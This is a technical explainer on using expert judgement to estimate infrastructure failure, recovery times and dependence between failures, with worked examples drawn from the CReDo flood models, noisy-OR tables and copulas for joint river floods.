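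The tests also cast some doubt on the idea that people find duration questions easy. In the first round, 36% of the students relied on an example graph of past recoveries, compared with 9% of the professionals. Miles and colleagues removed the graph for the pilot. Professionals were more reluctant than students to give any estimate, and two pilot participants withdrew when they reached the estimation page. Many of the professionals knew enough about disasters to doubt that anyone could predict a recovery accurately. Even a manager who knows a network well may need to be told that a rough estimate with a wide range is acceptable.

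### Limits of these estimates

An estimate of this kind applies to one scenario. The Vancouver results describe what experts expect if a magnitude 7.3 earthquake happens, but not how likely such an earthquake is or how much damage a smaller one would do. To calculate annual risk, an analyst would need the probabilities of a range of earthquakes and recovery estimates for each, which could mean running the exercise many times.

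A recovery curve for a whole region also doesn't show which places recover first. If 70% of customers have power after two days, the telephone exchange may or may not be among them. Repair crews might well give an exchange priority over ordinary homes, in which case the regional curve would overstate the exchange's risk. Analysts tracing a cascade therefore have to ask separately about the sites that other systems depend on.

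Most exercises record little about uncertainty. Cao and colleagues point out that the Vancouver study included no uncertainty in its recovery estimates. *Assessing Lifeline Interdependencies and Restoration Performance in San Francisco Using Qualitative Methods* describes how the city's planners interviewed operators, held workshops across sectors, and rated every system on a common scale of disruption. But Miles and colleagues note that each of the resulting curves came from a different individual, with straight lines between the points and no measure of uncertainty. Readers therefore can't tell whether an estimate of a 6-hour power cut means 5 to 7 hours or 2 to 20. This matters for a telephone exchange with an 8-hour battery, which could run out of power only if the wider range is right.

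Computer simulation can produce a range of outcomes, but it also has gaps. *Characterizing uncertainty in city-wide disaster recovery through geospatial multi-lifeline restoration modeling* simulates a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in the District of North Vancouver. Its model covers water, wastewater, power and transport but omits telecoms, one of the three sectors that Chang and colleagues found to be central.

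Sharing estimates can also spread a mistake. If the power company says that electricity will return in 6 hours, the telecoms, water and hospital managers may all plan around that figure. Their revised estimates will then agree because they all rest on one company's judgement, even though the agreement looks like confirmation from four sectors. People who had run earlier exercises told Miles and colleagues that experts can anchor on the views of the most senior or specialised person present.

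The experts need to share information, because the telecoms manager has to know about the power supply. But it is better to ask first what would happen to the telephone exchange in a power cut of 6 hours, 12 hours or three days, before anyone has seen the power company's estimate of how long a cut would last. Those answers remain useful if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Recording them also lets the analyst see how far each expert moved after the discussion, and whether a newly discovered dependency or a colleague's opinion was the reason.

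## Estimating the probability that linked assets fail

Recovery estimates assume that an event has already happened. To decide which sites to protect, a company also needs to know how likely each one is to fail and how much that probability rises when a supplier fails. Britain's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), which began in 2021, set out to estimate these probabilities for floods. It built a digital twin (a computer model of real infrastructure) from the data of UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and the telecoms group BT.

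*Extension to new climate risks* (Daniel and Christou, 2023) explains that the companies' own staff had to supply many of the probabilities because no standard data describe in enough detail how assets behave in extreme weather.

### One pumping station

Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo Technical Report 3* applies the method to a single wastewater pumping station in a coastal flood. The first step was to draw a diagram of causes and effects. Dent (2023), in *Digital Twin based decision support*, explains that researchers drew it with field operatives, and that an arrow from one event to another means the first changes the probability of the second. A general diagram for any asset included permissions and site access. The diagram for a specific asset added wet electronics and backup power. The station could also fail indirectly if it lost its power supply, its telecoms link or the road to it.

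The operatives then estimated probabilities for six items:

- the pumps are overwhelmed
- the pumps fail, given the flood defences and the depth of water
- the backup generator is unavailable
- the electrics burn out if they flood
- someone has stolen the backup batteries
- someone has stolen the backup diesel.

The last two show why the researchers asked field staff. A company's asset register would list the generator, but probably not the chance that its fuel tank is empty. Each operative made an estimate, and the group then agreed on a shared one using a modified version of SHELF, a procedure covered in the section on combining experts.

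These estimates went into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of conditional probabilities for each item. A simplified example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. Suppose that at a certain flood depth, water has a 25% chance of reaching the electrics and a 90% chance of ruining them if it does. The electrics then fail with probability 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. If mains power has a 30% chance of failing and the backup a 20% chance of being unavailable, the station has no power with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Assuming that these two problems are independent at that depth and that nothing else can stop the station, its probability of failure is

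1 − (1 − 0.225) × (1 − 0.06) = 0.27

According to Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo report 3*, operational researchers then use the failure probabilities to calculate the knock-on effects across the whole network. The 27% already includes the chance of a power cut, so a cascade model that also stops the station whenever its substation fails would count power cuts twice and overstate the risk. It is safer to give the researchers two conditional probabilities, 22.5% when mains power is on and 38% when it is off, so that the model can use the one that matches the state of the substation.

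*A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) describes one way to use such probabilities to simulate a cascade. The analyst calculates each asset's failure probability from the local weather, then uses that probability to draw at random whether the asset fails. The draws for all the assets form one failure scenario, and the network simulation starts by removing the assets that failed. With mains power on, the pumping station would fail in about 225 of every 1,000 scenarios.

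CReDo's first cascade model was much simpler. It treated an asset as working if it was dry and failed if it was wet, according to *The Digital Twin Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) moves to a new phase* by DAFNI, the data platform that hosts the project. Under that rule, a flooded asset failed even if the company had mounted its equipment above the water. The pumping station study showed that a more realistic model was possible, and its code was written for DAFNI's platform. However, Digital Twin Hub's *Conceptually expanding and testing future expert elicitation methodologies* describes the resulting networks only as models that CReDo could potentially use.

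The first phase also assumed that flooding peaked everywhere at once, and it did not cover recovery times. The flooding assumption probably overstates how many assets fail together, because a real flood reaches some sites after others have drained. It also leaves out the order of events. For example, a crew bringing a generator can keep the pumps going only if it arrives before the road floods. Digital Twin Hub recommends that future models include the sequence of failures and the speed of recovery.

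### Conditional probability tables

In a Bayesian network, every item that has causes needs a conditional probability table, which gives the item's probability for each combination of those causes. If the pumping station has two possible causes of failure, loss of power and loss of telecoms, its table has four rows: neither lost, only power lost, only telecoms lost, and both lost.

Each additional cause doubles the table, because every existing row splits into one with the new cause and one without it. An item with n two-state causes therefore needs 2^n probabilities. Ten causes need 1,024, which would take an expert about 17 hours at a minute per answer.

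Items with more than two states need still more. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, give the general formula:

number of probabilities = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n) × (s_c − 1)

Here s_1 to s_n are how many states each cause has, and s_c is how many the item itself has. The formula subtracts 1 because each row must add up to 100%, so the last probability follows from the others. If the pumping station can be working, degraded or failed, and it has ten two-state causes, its table needs 2,048 probabilities. This problem arose in CReDo's second phase, which added degraded states for assets in hot weather.

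Drury and colleagues warn that experts tire under such a load and become more prone to bias. Many rows would also describe situations no one has seen, such as a station that has lost power, telecoms and road access but has dry electrics.

### The noisy-OR shortcut

The noisy-OR model fills in the whole table from one number for each cause and one for everything else:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − λ0) ∏(1 − λi)

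λi is the probability that cause i, when present, is enough to stop the station by itself. λ0 is the probability that something outside the list stops it. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the causes present are multiplied together. Each term is the chance of surviving one threat, so their product is the chance of surviving them all.

Suppose λ0 is 0.02, and the λ for losing power is 0.8. Losing telecoms has a λ of 0.3, perhaps because the control room can no longer restart a pump remotely. The formula then gives all four rows of the table.

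| Power | Telecoms | Calculation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 − 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Lost | On | 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 | 0.80 |
| On | Lost | 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Lost | Lost | 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.86 |

With only two causes, this saves one question. With ten causes, the expert gives 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

Experts do not naturally think in λs, so the wording of the questions matters. If an analyst asks how likely the station is to fail when only telecoms is down, the answer will include the background risk λ0. The analyst can remove it with λi = 1 − (1 − answer) / (1 − λ0). When λ0 is 0.02, an answer of 0.30 gives a λi of 0.29. But at an old station where λ0 is 0.20, the same answer gives 0.125, and skipping the correction would more than double the estimated effect of losing telecoms.

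### When causes do not act independently

Noisy-OR assumes that each cause acts independently, so whether one stops the station has no bearing on whether another would. The causes can still trigger one another. A power cut can bring down the phone network, as in Lancaster, and the formula still works because it applies to whichever causes are present. Another part of the model describes how the link between power and telecoms affects how often both are lost.

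Backup equipment breaks the noisy-OR assumption. Suppose a station has mains power and a generator. Losing the mains stops the station with probability 0.05, since the generator usually takes over, and losing the generator alone has no effect. If both are lost, noisy-OR gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 1, or about 7%, although a station with no power is certain to stop. The batteries and diesel in CReDo's example create the same problem, because stealing them matters only when the mains fails. The error is especially serious in cascade models because cascades can remove a main supply and its backup together.

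Some causes also reduce the effect of others. The Lancaster engineers cut power to their substation so that the flood would do less damage. A noisy-OR model can't represent this, because an extra cause can never lower the probability of failure. *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks* (2023) instead uses a shortcut called the DeMorgan model for events that some influences promote and others inhibit, and demonstrates it on a water management example.

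Drury and colleagues consider the independence assumption too strong for most complex systems, so they group the causes that interact. Experts estimate the probability of failure for each combination of causes within a group, and a formula like noisy-OR then combines the groups. The mains supply and the generator would form one group, so the experts could state directly that losing both is far worse than losing only one. If ten two-state causes fell into five pairs, the experts would need to give 20 probabilities, four for each pair. They would first have to say which causes interact, but engineers can answer that without using probabilities.

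### From interviews to an online tool

Shortcuts like these reduce the number of questions about each asset, but CReDo also had too many assets to ask experts about each one. Digital Twin Hub saw the greatest benefit in applying the method to a network of hundreds or thousands of assets. UK Power Networks' *SIF Discovery Round 2 Close Down Report Document* (2025) concludes that the interviews produced useful failure models but took too much time and specialist expertise to scale up. Dent adds that companies can spend little effort on any one asset, particularly in local infrastructure, and that specialists designed the methods for other specialists.

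Some analysts use less detailed information because data on individual dependencies are often scarce or too sensitive to share, as *Assessing flood-conditioned power dependency of urban rail transit* (2026) notes. The study's model of London matches the rail network to substations by geographical proximity. This method can cover a whole city without interviews, but the nearest substation may not be the one that supplies the line.

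In CReDo's second phase, in 2022 and 2023, the team ran new expert elicitation sessions with a modified method intended to overcome the drawbacks of the first and make better use of the experts' time. The team also developed more detailed flood failure models and began work on extreme heat.

CReDo+, the follow-up project led by UK Power Networks, aims to replace much of the interviewing with an online tool. Engineers would use the tool to build a diagram and send out questionnaires, and it would turn the answers into a Bayesian network. In the first stage in 2023, asset managers chose extreme heat as the test case because they understood it poorly. Heat shortens battery life and reduces the load that transformers and cables can carry.

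*CReDo+ Extension to new climate risks* (2024) reports the results of the second stage. The team still needed seven sessions to structure the models and five to elicit probabilities, using nine questionnaires. The models covered substations, overhead lines and pole systems, with ten heat risks and two measures to reduce them. In an example from UK Power Networks' *Climate Resilience Demonstrator → Climate Resilience Decision Optimiser* (2024), the temperature is 42°C for three days. A remote terminal unit, which lets the control room operate a site from a distance, may overheat, a cable termination may develop a fault, or the incoming supply may fail. Backup generation and rerouting affect whether customers lose power.

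The team then built a demonstration that traced heat-related failures from one network to another. It used synthetic asset data and simplified cascade rules. The heatwaves were synthetic too, because climate data were sparse between 40°C and 45°C. The demonstration showed that the software worked from end to end, but with these inputs, the failures it mapped were not a forecast for any real place.

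The prototype tool let a user build a model, write a questionnaire, enter probabilities and export the result. The team acknowledged that the tool needed very significant further work before it could support real models, and found in testing that staff at UK Power Networks did not understand it well. Moving to questionnaires also removes the kind of discussion that exposed misread questions in Bell and colleagues' grid workshop. An engineer who fills in a form alone might never discover such a mistake.

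Connected Places Catapult's *Climate demonstrator secures 10 million funding to boost energy resilience* announced the funding for the current stage. *CReDO+ Beta* (Daniel, 2025) set March 2026 as the target for a first working release, which asset managers at UK Power Networks would test in their network planning. The plan runs to 2028 in three releases. Electricity and gas networks join in the first two, and Anglian Water, Thames Water and BT join in the third. Cascades between sectors, which originally motivated CReDo, will therefore be among the last things the new platform can model with the companies' data. Daniel reports that UK Power Networks already uses insights from CReDo in its business planning, but in December 2025 DAFNI's *CReDo OFGEM SIF Beta* still described the elicitation tool as an objective.

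### Judging the collapse of a whole grid

Bell and colleagues started instead with the shutdown of an entire power system. Experts judged the intermediate stages in the team's event tree, such as whether grid operators would correct a dangerously low frequency before it triggered further failures.

Britain, for example, has an automatic scheme that disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. Low frequency can bring down the whole grid only if this scheme fails, either because the cascade moves too quickly or because disconnecting customers does not stabilise the system.

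The eleven panellists included transmission and distribution network operators, specialists in protection equipment, a power station operator and an academic. International experts, some from countries that had experienced major outages, had already reviewed the event tree and the draft questions. For each question, the panellists gave three values that they thought the true probability had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding, respectively. They also answered test questions about past incidents on the same grid. They could revise their answers after seeing and discussing the group's anonymous responses.

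Bell and colleagues could not publish the resulting probabilities because of confidentiality, but they published charts of the answers to three questions. On one question, three experts changed their best estimates significantly after the discussion. On another, the panel reached no consensus, and two experts made their ranges much wider. On the third, one expert's estimates remained far from the others' and had very wide ranges in both rounds, while another expert narrowed an initially very wide range after the discussion.

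Bell and colleagues interpret the wide ranges as a sign that those experts saw the uncertainty as inherent in the subject. But an expert who widens a range after a discussion may instead have learned how much he doesn't know, in which case better information could narrow it again. The charts don't show which interpretation is right, and without the probabilities, outsiders can't compare the panel's overall answer with the grid's record.

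The most important judgement was whether operators would relieve a stressed grid, and making it depended heavily on experience in system operation. Specialists in overhead lines or protection helped the others understand how failures develop, but fewer than eleven panel members had first-hand knowledge of this question. Bell and colleagues admit that a day and a half was too short and that the questions were difficult for people unfamiliar with probabilities. The exercise excluded deliberate attacks, so it could not give the total probability of a shutdown.

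### Asking about the parts or the whole

A field operative can say from experience what flood water does to a control panel, and a company may have inspection records to compare with the answer. Estimates for individual assets also show where to spend money. If most of a station's risk comes from water reaching its electrical equipment, raising that equipment will reduce the risk more than buying a second generator.

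But a model built from parts contains only the failures that someone thought to include. The λ0 term in noisy-OR allows for unknown causes at one asset, but it can't represent an overlooked link that makes twenty assets fail together. Questions about stages of a collapse are better here because "cascades leading to" a given result covers every path, including those that no one has listed. But the analyst learns little from the answers about which equipment to fix.

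Multiplying several estimates can compound their errors. Suppose a grid has two serious frequency problems a year, the operators fail to correct one in 50 of them, and the automatic defence then fails one time in 20. The expected rate of collapse is 2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. If both probabilities are actually three times as high, the rate is 0.018 a year, or about once in 56 years. Asking experts directly for the rate of collapse would avoid the multiplication, but they would have almost no experience to base their answer on.

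The choice of approach should depend on the purpose of the exercise. A company deciding which of fifty substations should get flood barriers needs an estimate for each site. An operator deciding how much to invest in restarting the grid after a total shutdown can work with the probability of such a shutdown, and Bell and colleagues suggest that their results could support this decision.

An analyst who has time can check a model built from parts against a direct estimate from experts. Before seeing the model's results, experienced control room staff could say how often they would expect a failure across the region. If they say once a century and the model gives once a decade, the model may understate how reliable backups are, or the staff may be relying on a quiet period in the grid's history. The analyst could then go through the model's largest cascades with the staff and ask where each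 one would have stopped, since the comparison alone would not show which estimate was wrong.

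## Estimating how far failures go together

Knowing how likely each asset is to fail does not tell an analyst how often several will fail together. Take two substations on neighbouring rivers, each of which floods in 10% of years. If the same storms always flood both, then both are under water in 10% of years. If a wet year on one river always means a dry year on the other, they never flood together. Any figure in between is possible too. For any two events A and B, the limits are

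max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit applies because two events can't coincide more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the events are so common that their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If each substation flooded in 60% of years, the total would be 120%, so both would flood in at least 20% of years.

If the two substations flooded independently, the probability that both flood in a given year would be 10% × 10%, or 1%, which is close to the bottom of the range. If an expert judges that the second substation floods in half of the years when the first does, then P(B|A) = 0.5 and the joint probability is 5%. The company would then lose both about once in 20 years instead of once in 100.

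### From two events to eighteen

The range can be even wider with more events. Suppose a company has 18 substations, each with a 10% chance of flooding in a given year. Dependence between the floods doesn't change the average number of substations that flood each year, which is 1.8, but it can greatly change other results.

| | At least one floods | At least three flood | All 18 flood |
|---|---|---|---|
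| They always flood together | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They flood independently | 85% | 27% | Practically zero |
| Highest possible value | 100% | 60% | 10% |

The 85% is 1 − 0.9^18. The probability of at least one flood can reach 100% because the 18 separate probabilities add up to 180%, enough for every year to have a flood if the floods are spread out. A company with two mobile generators would care most about the middle column. The worst pattern for that company is that exactly three substations flood in 60% of years, a different three each time, and none flood in the rest. Each substation would still flood in 0.6 × 3/18, or 10%, of years.

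Spreading the floods out makes some damage certain, while bunching them together makes a total loss as likely as possible, so no single pattern is the worst for every purpose. Eighteen separate estimates fit all of these patterns, so they cannot show which one is right, however carefully the experts made them. The Delphi study of AI experts described in a later section has the same limitation because it did not collect a joint probability.

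### Ways of asking about dependence

Experts can supply the missing information in several forms. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the methods and identifies 53 case studies in which analysts elicited dependence. For events that either happen or don't, the analyst can ask for a joint or conditional probability. For quantities that vary by degree, such as a river's highest flow each year, the analyst can also ask for a correlation, or for the probability that one quantity is above its median if another is above its own.

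Converting one kind of answer into another requires an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution. A copula provides that shape by joining separate probability distributions into one joint distribution and describing how the quantities depend on each other. The analyst first turns each quantity into a percentile, so a peak flow higher than 90% of the river's annual peaks becomes 0.9. The copula C(u, v) then gives the probability that the first river's percentile is at most u and the second's is at most v. Because it works with percentiles, the same copula can join quantities with very different distributions. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) illustrates this with plots of two quantities at three levels of correlation, keeping their separate distributions unchanged.

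The normal copula takes its shape from the bell-shaped normal distribution and has one parameter for each pair of quantities, the correlation ρ. Under this copula, the answer to the question about medians is

P(Y above its median, given that X is above its median) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the quantities are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the answer is 50%. An answer of 75% means arcsin(ρ) is π/4, so ρ is about 0.71. The table shows how an expert with this belief about two rivers would answer six questions.

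| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely are both rivers to have a one-in-ten-year peak in the same year? | 4.7% |
| If the first river has a one-in-ten-year peak, how likely is the second to have one? | 47% |
| What is the rank correlation between the two rivers' annual peaks? | 0.69 |
| If the first river's peak is above its median, how likely is the second's to be above its own? | 75% |
| Of two years picked at random, how likely is the year with the higher peak on the first river to have the higher peak on the second as well? | 75% |
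| From 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive), how strong is the relationship? | About 6 |

The rank correlation compares the order of the years and ignores the actual flows, so a few enormous floods can't dominate it. The analyst converts an answer on the verbal scale by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3.

Experts can also describe dependence between events in words. Werner and colleagues cite a method for estimating human error in which the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. If the second error has a 10% probability by itself, its probability after a first error is 10% with zero dependence, 14.5% with low, 23% with medium, 55% with high and 100% with complete dependence. The words are easy to use, but in this example choosing "high" instead of "medium" more than doubles the probability.

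### Why ordinary years say little about extreme ones

An expert who has watched two rivers for decades may have a good idea of how often they are above their medians together. But substations flood in extreme years, and the same answer about medians is compatible with very different extremes. The Gumbel copula, which allows high values to cluster more strongly, shows how different they can be. Zhang and Shields (2018), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, give its formula as

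C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

where θ sets the strength of the dependence. To match the expert's 75%, both rivers must be below their medians together in 37.5% of years. Setting u and v to 0.5 and C to 0.375 gives 2^(1/θ) = 1.415, so θ is almost exactly 2. The table compares the two copulas when the first river has a peak of a given rarity.

| First river's peak | Second river has an equally rare peak: normal copula | Gumbel copula | Independent rivers |
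|---|---|---|---|
| Above its median | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| One year in 10 | 47% | 61% | 10% |
| One year in 100 | 27% | 59% | 1% |
| One year in 1,000 | 17% | 59% | 0.1% |

As the peaks become rarer, the values in such a column approach a limit called the upper-tail dependence. This is the probability that an extreme flood on one river comes with an equally extreme flood on the other, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. For the Gumbel copula it is 2 − 2^(1/θ), or about 0.59, so more than half of the rarest floods on the first river would coincide with equally rare floods on the second. For the normal copula it is zero, so the worst floods would almost always hit one river alone.

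The normal copula has zero tail dependence, but at the one-in-100-year level it still makes a joint flood 27 times as likely as independence would. The chance of one flood given the other falls towards zero slowly as floods become more extreme, and it is still well above zero at the levels that matter for many engineering decisions.

The choice of copula can still change a decision. Suppose the company builds barriers so that each substation floods only in a one-in-100-year peak. The two would then flood together about once in 370 years under the normal copula and once in 170 years under the Gumbel. Past records are unlikely to show which copula is right. In 50 years of data, the expected number of years in which both rivers had one-in-ten-year peaks is 2.4 under the normal copula and 3.1 under the Gumbel, a difference that chance could easily produce.

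The choice of copula also depends on whether high or low values are dangerous. The Gumbel copula links high values more strongly than low ones. If the company were worried about drought instead, a one-in-100-year low flow on the first river would coincide with an equally low flow on the second 15% of the time under the Gumbel copula and 27% under the normal. The Student-t copula, another common choice, links high and low values equally strongly. With the same 75% answer and a typical setting of four degrees of freedom, its tail dependence is about 0.40.

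More data about each quantity separately would not correct a wrong assumption about how the quantities depend on each other. Zhang and Shields estimated a property of a glass-fibre composite from the properties of its ingredients. As their data grew, the estimate that used a flexible choice of copulas approached the true value, while estimates that assumed independence or an arbitrary normal correlation remained biased.

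Werner and colleagues found that analysts often ask experts for a copula's parameters without justifying the type of copula. They criticise, for example, the wide use of the normal copula in financial modelling before the financial crash. Several of them were working on an alternative, in which experts answer the conditional question at a series of thresholds and the analyst compares their answers with the curves for different copulas. Answers of 75%, 60% and 60% for the first three rows of the table would fit the Gumbel copula, while 75%, 50% and 25% would fit the normal. The method therefore relies on experts being able to tell these probabilities apart.

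### How accurately people judge dependence

Analysts have mostly chosen conditional probabilities, which can go directly into a Bayesian network. Such networks made up 61% of the uses Werner and colleagues counted in their case studies. About 24% of the case studies drew on experts in infrastructure, the second most common field after ecology and the environment.

In experiments, however, people have often done better with correlations. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two studies. MBA students with basic statistical training judged relationships such as those between people's height and weight, and between shares and stock market indices. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers, and the students found it less difficult than the other methods. Conditional probability came fourth for accuracy and joint probability last.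 Training in a method helped, as did averaging one person's answers from several methods. Familiarity with the quantities helped somewhat.

Other research is less favourable about people's ability to estimate correlations. Werner and colleagues cite work from 1982 in which even trained statisticians had trouble estimating them from scatter plots, and a 1997 study which found that people looking at such plots judge how far the points are from a perfect line. They also describe a 2010 experiment in which Revie and colleagues compared five methods, using participants familiar with basic statistics and pairs of quantities such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. In the most accurate method, which did not mention correlation, participants learned that one quantity was higher than expected and revised their estimate of the other. When participants were instead asked how much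 their uncertainty would shrink, many gave answers of zero or negative correlation, although every real correlation was positive.

Results for trained experts are also mixed. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues tested 14 people in 2013 on how sulphur dioxide emissions relate to fine particles in the air in Alabama. Some estimated correlations and others estimated conditional probabilities, using two versions of the model. The three most accurate experts all estimated correlations, but the conditional probabilities were better on average across the two versions. They drew no firm conclusion because the difference between the versions could have affected the results.

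These tests mostly involve few participants and simple relationships. Most adults have a fair idea of how weight varies with height because they have seen thousands of people. Even experts lack that much experience with cascades, such as those that follow regional floods, so the finding that correlations are easy to judge may not carry over to them.

*Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, on the River Meuse. Seven specialists in hydrology or flood risk estimated how closely the flood peaks on ten tributaries are correlated. Each expert used a program to draw a network of the tributaries and assign correlations to the links, and the program calculated the remaining correlations. The experts finished within half an hour. They found scatter plots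 more helpful than a graph that converted correlations into exact conditional probabilities.

The team compared the results with 106 recorded flood events on nine of the tributaries. Each expert's score is 1 if they match every observed correlation and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. For a single pair of rivers, an estimate of 0.5 when the true correlation is 0.7 would score 0.87, but nine tributaries have 36 correlations, and errors in all of them reduce the score. All seven experts scored between 0.165 and 0.444, above the 0.15 that only 5% of randomly generated networks exceeded. Only two passed a comparable test on flood size. Doing well on dependence did not guarantee doing well on flood size, as the expert with the second-best score for dependence had one of the two worst for flood size.

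The random networks are a fairly low standard, since anyone would expect neighbouring rivers to rise together. A harder test would compare the experts with a simple rule that gave every pair the same moderate correlation. Rongen and colleagues also didn't ask about tail dependence, because they used a normal copula, which cannot represent it. Their results are an encouraging sign that the experts understood the overall pattern, but they don't show that the experts could have chosen between the two copulas in the table above.

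### Answers that cannot all be true

An expert can give a conditional probability that is impossible given how often each failure happens. Suppose a substation floods in 10% of years and a telephone exchange fails in 2%. An expert says that if the substation floods, the exchange has a 50% chance of failing. Both would then happen in 5% of years, which is impossible because the exchange fails in only 2%. The highest conditional probability consistent with the first two figures is 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

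The expert may have estimated the probability of a flood given a failed exchange, rather than the probability of a failed exchange given a flood. This mistake is known as confusion of the inverse. Perhaps the exchange almost never fails unless the substation does, so 90% of its failures come with a flooded substation. If the exchange has a 2% chance of failing and the substation has a 10% chance of flooding, the probability of a failed exchange given a flood is 0.9 × 0.02/0.10, or 18%. Asking the expert for both probabilities and comparing them would reveal the confusion.

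Such errors were common enough in the experiments to affect the choice of method. In the study by Clemen and colleagues, asking for conditional probabilities was among the methods most prone to inconsistent answers, and the joint probabilities people gave often implied impossible correlations. People also tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. In an older experiment, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found similar problems with conditional probabilities but reduced them considerably by giving participants a table of the joint probabilities.

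When an expert estimates a probability under one condition, that answer limits what she can consistently say once a second condition is added. Suppose two unrelated rivers, A and B, both feed a third, C. An expert says that if A is above its median, C has a 75% chance of being above its own. B is above its median in half of the years when A is, so 75% must be the average of C's chances in those years with B high and with B low. Neither chance can exceed 100%, so neither can be below 50%. If the expert says 40% when A and B are both high, at least one of her answers is wrong, even though 40% seems reasonable by itself.

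Correlations avoid these problems for a single pair, because any value from −1 to 1 is possible. With three or more quantities they have to fit one another. If rivers A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C can't be unrelated. Their correlation has to be between

0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.62

and 1. An expert who said 0.5 would have described three rivers that cannot exist. The contradiction appears if the analyst puts all three flows on a common scale with a variance of 1, then adds A to C and subtracts 1.8 times B. The variance of the result would be −0.24, but a variance can't be negative. Mathematicians say that the correlation matrix, the table of all the pairwise correlations, is not positive semi-definite.

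Ten tributaries form 45 pairs, so an expert who fills in the table one pair at a time could easily break such a rule without noticing. An analyst can replace an impossible table with a similar possible one, but this changes some of the expert's answers. Werner and colleagues point out that the expert's confidence in the result depends on whether he accepts the changes.

The Meuse study prevented the problem through its design. For some of the links in the network, the experts gave a conditional correlation, which measures how closely two rivers go together when other rivers are held fixed. Any set of such values produces a valid table. The program also showed the experts which ordinary correlations were still possible after each answer. These limits guarantee consistency, but they can make the task less natural. For example, an expert who wants to enter 0.5 may not understand why the program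 only accepts 0.62 or more.

### Asking about mechanisms

An analyst can ask experts what would make two failures happen together, instead of how strongly the failures are related. Arbenz and Canestraro developed such a method for insurance in 2012, and Werner and colleagues describe its steps. Experts list the causes that could make the first quantity extreme. For each cause, they estimate how likely it is to be present when the first quantity is extreme, and how likely it is to make the second quantity extreme too. The analyst multiplies the two probabilities for each cause and adds up the results.

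The table applies the method to the two rivers with invented figures.

| Cause of an extreme peak on the first river | Probability that this was the cause | Probability that it also makes the second river extreme | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm across the region | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| Local thunderstorm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Release of water from a dam | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.515 |

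The second river therefore has about a 52% chance of an extreme peak when the first has one. The questions directly concern extreme years, and they are about weather and dams, which hydrologists know better than copulas. The actuaries who used the method found it easy. Experts can also use the causes to see what might reduce the risk. For example, a new rule for releasing water from the dam would hardly change the joint probability, because almost all of it comes from regional storms.

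The calculation is approximate. It counts some floods twice if the causes overlap, and it assumes that once the cause is known, an extreme peak on the first river provides no further information about the second. That assumption is doubtful for storms, because a storm that produced an extreme peak on one river was probably severe. The expert should therefore base the 0.80 on storms of that severity, not on regional storms in general.

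There is limited evidence that asking about mechanisms makes estimates more accurate. In a 2004 study by Zagorecki and Druzdzel, people used a small simulation to learn how three causes could make an imaginary rock defy gravity, then estimated the causes' effects in several formats. Their estimates were most accurate when they judged each cause with the others absent, as noisy-OR requires, and least accurate when they gave conditional probabilities directly. But the causes were artificial, and the participants had just watched them operate, whereas experts on cascades rarely see one cause in isolation.

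The Meuse study is less encouraging. Two of the seven experts linked the tributaries through rainfall, the common cause of their floods, while the others mostly linked neighbouring rivers. The two who used rainfall scored 0.284 and 0.268, ranking fifth and sixth. Two experts are too few to show whether including the common cause helps, but it was not enough by itself to produce good correlations.

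### Giving a range

Experts who can't give a single figure for how likely two failures are to happen together may still be able to narrow the range. Suppose two substations each have a 10% chance of flooding in a given year. If the experts agree only that a flood at one doesn't make a flood at the other less likely, the chance that both flood in the same year is between 1% and 10%. If they think the second floods in 30% to 70% of the years when the first does, the chance is between 3% and 7%.

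A range may be all the company needs. If a second mobile generator is worth its cost whenever the joint probability is above 2%, the company should buy it, and further questions about dependence would waste the experts' time. If the generator is worthwhile only above 5%, the analyst needs to work on whether the joint probability is that high. For the 18 substations, a range for each pair would narrow the possibilities but could still leave a wide range for the probability of losing three or more at once, because pairwise probabilities don't determine how likely larger groups are to fail together.

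### Searching for the worst case

When experts can say almost nothing about dependence, an analyst can look for the kind that would do the most harm. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018) present such a method for engineering models in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*. They note that most reliability studies assume independent inputs because information usually exists only for each input separately, and that earlier research found this assumption can understate the probability of failure.

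The method keeps each input's distribution fixed and changes only the copula. For two inputs, the analyst tries a series of dependence strengths, from perfect opposition to perfect agreement. At each strength, a computer draws many pairs of inputs, runs the engineering model on them and calculates a low percentile of the safety measure. The strength that gives the lowest percentile is the worst case. When there are too many inputs to try every combination, the algorithm searches for the pairs that affect the result most and adds them one at a time.

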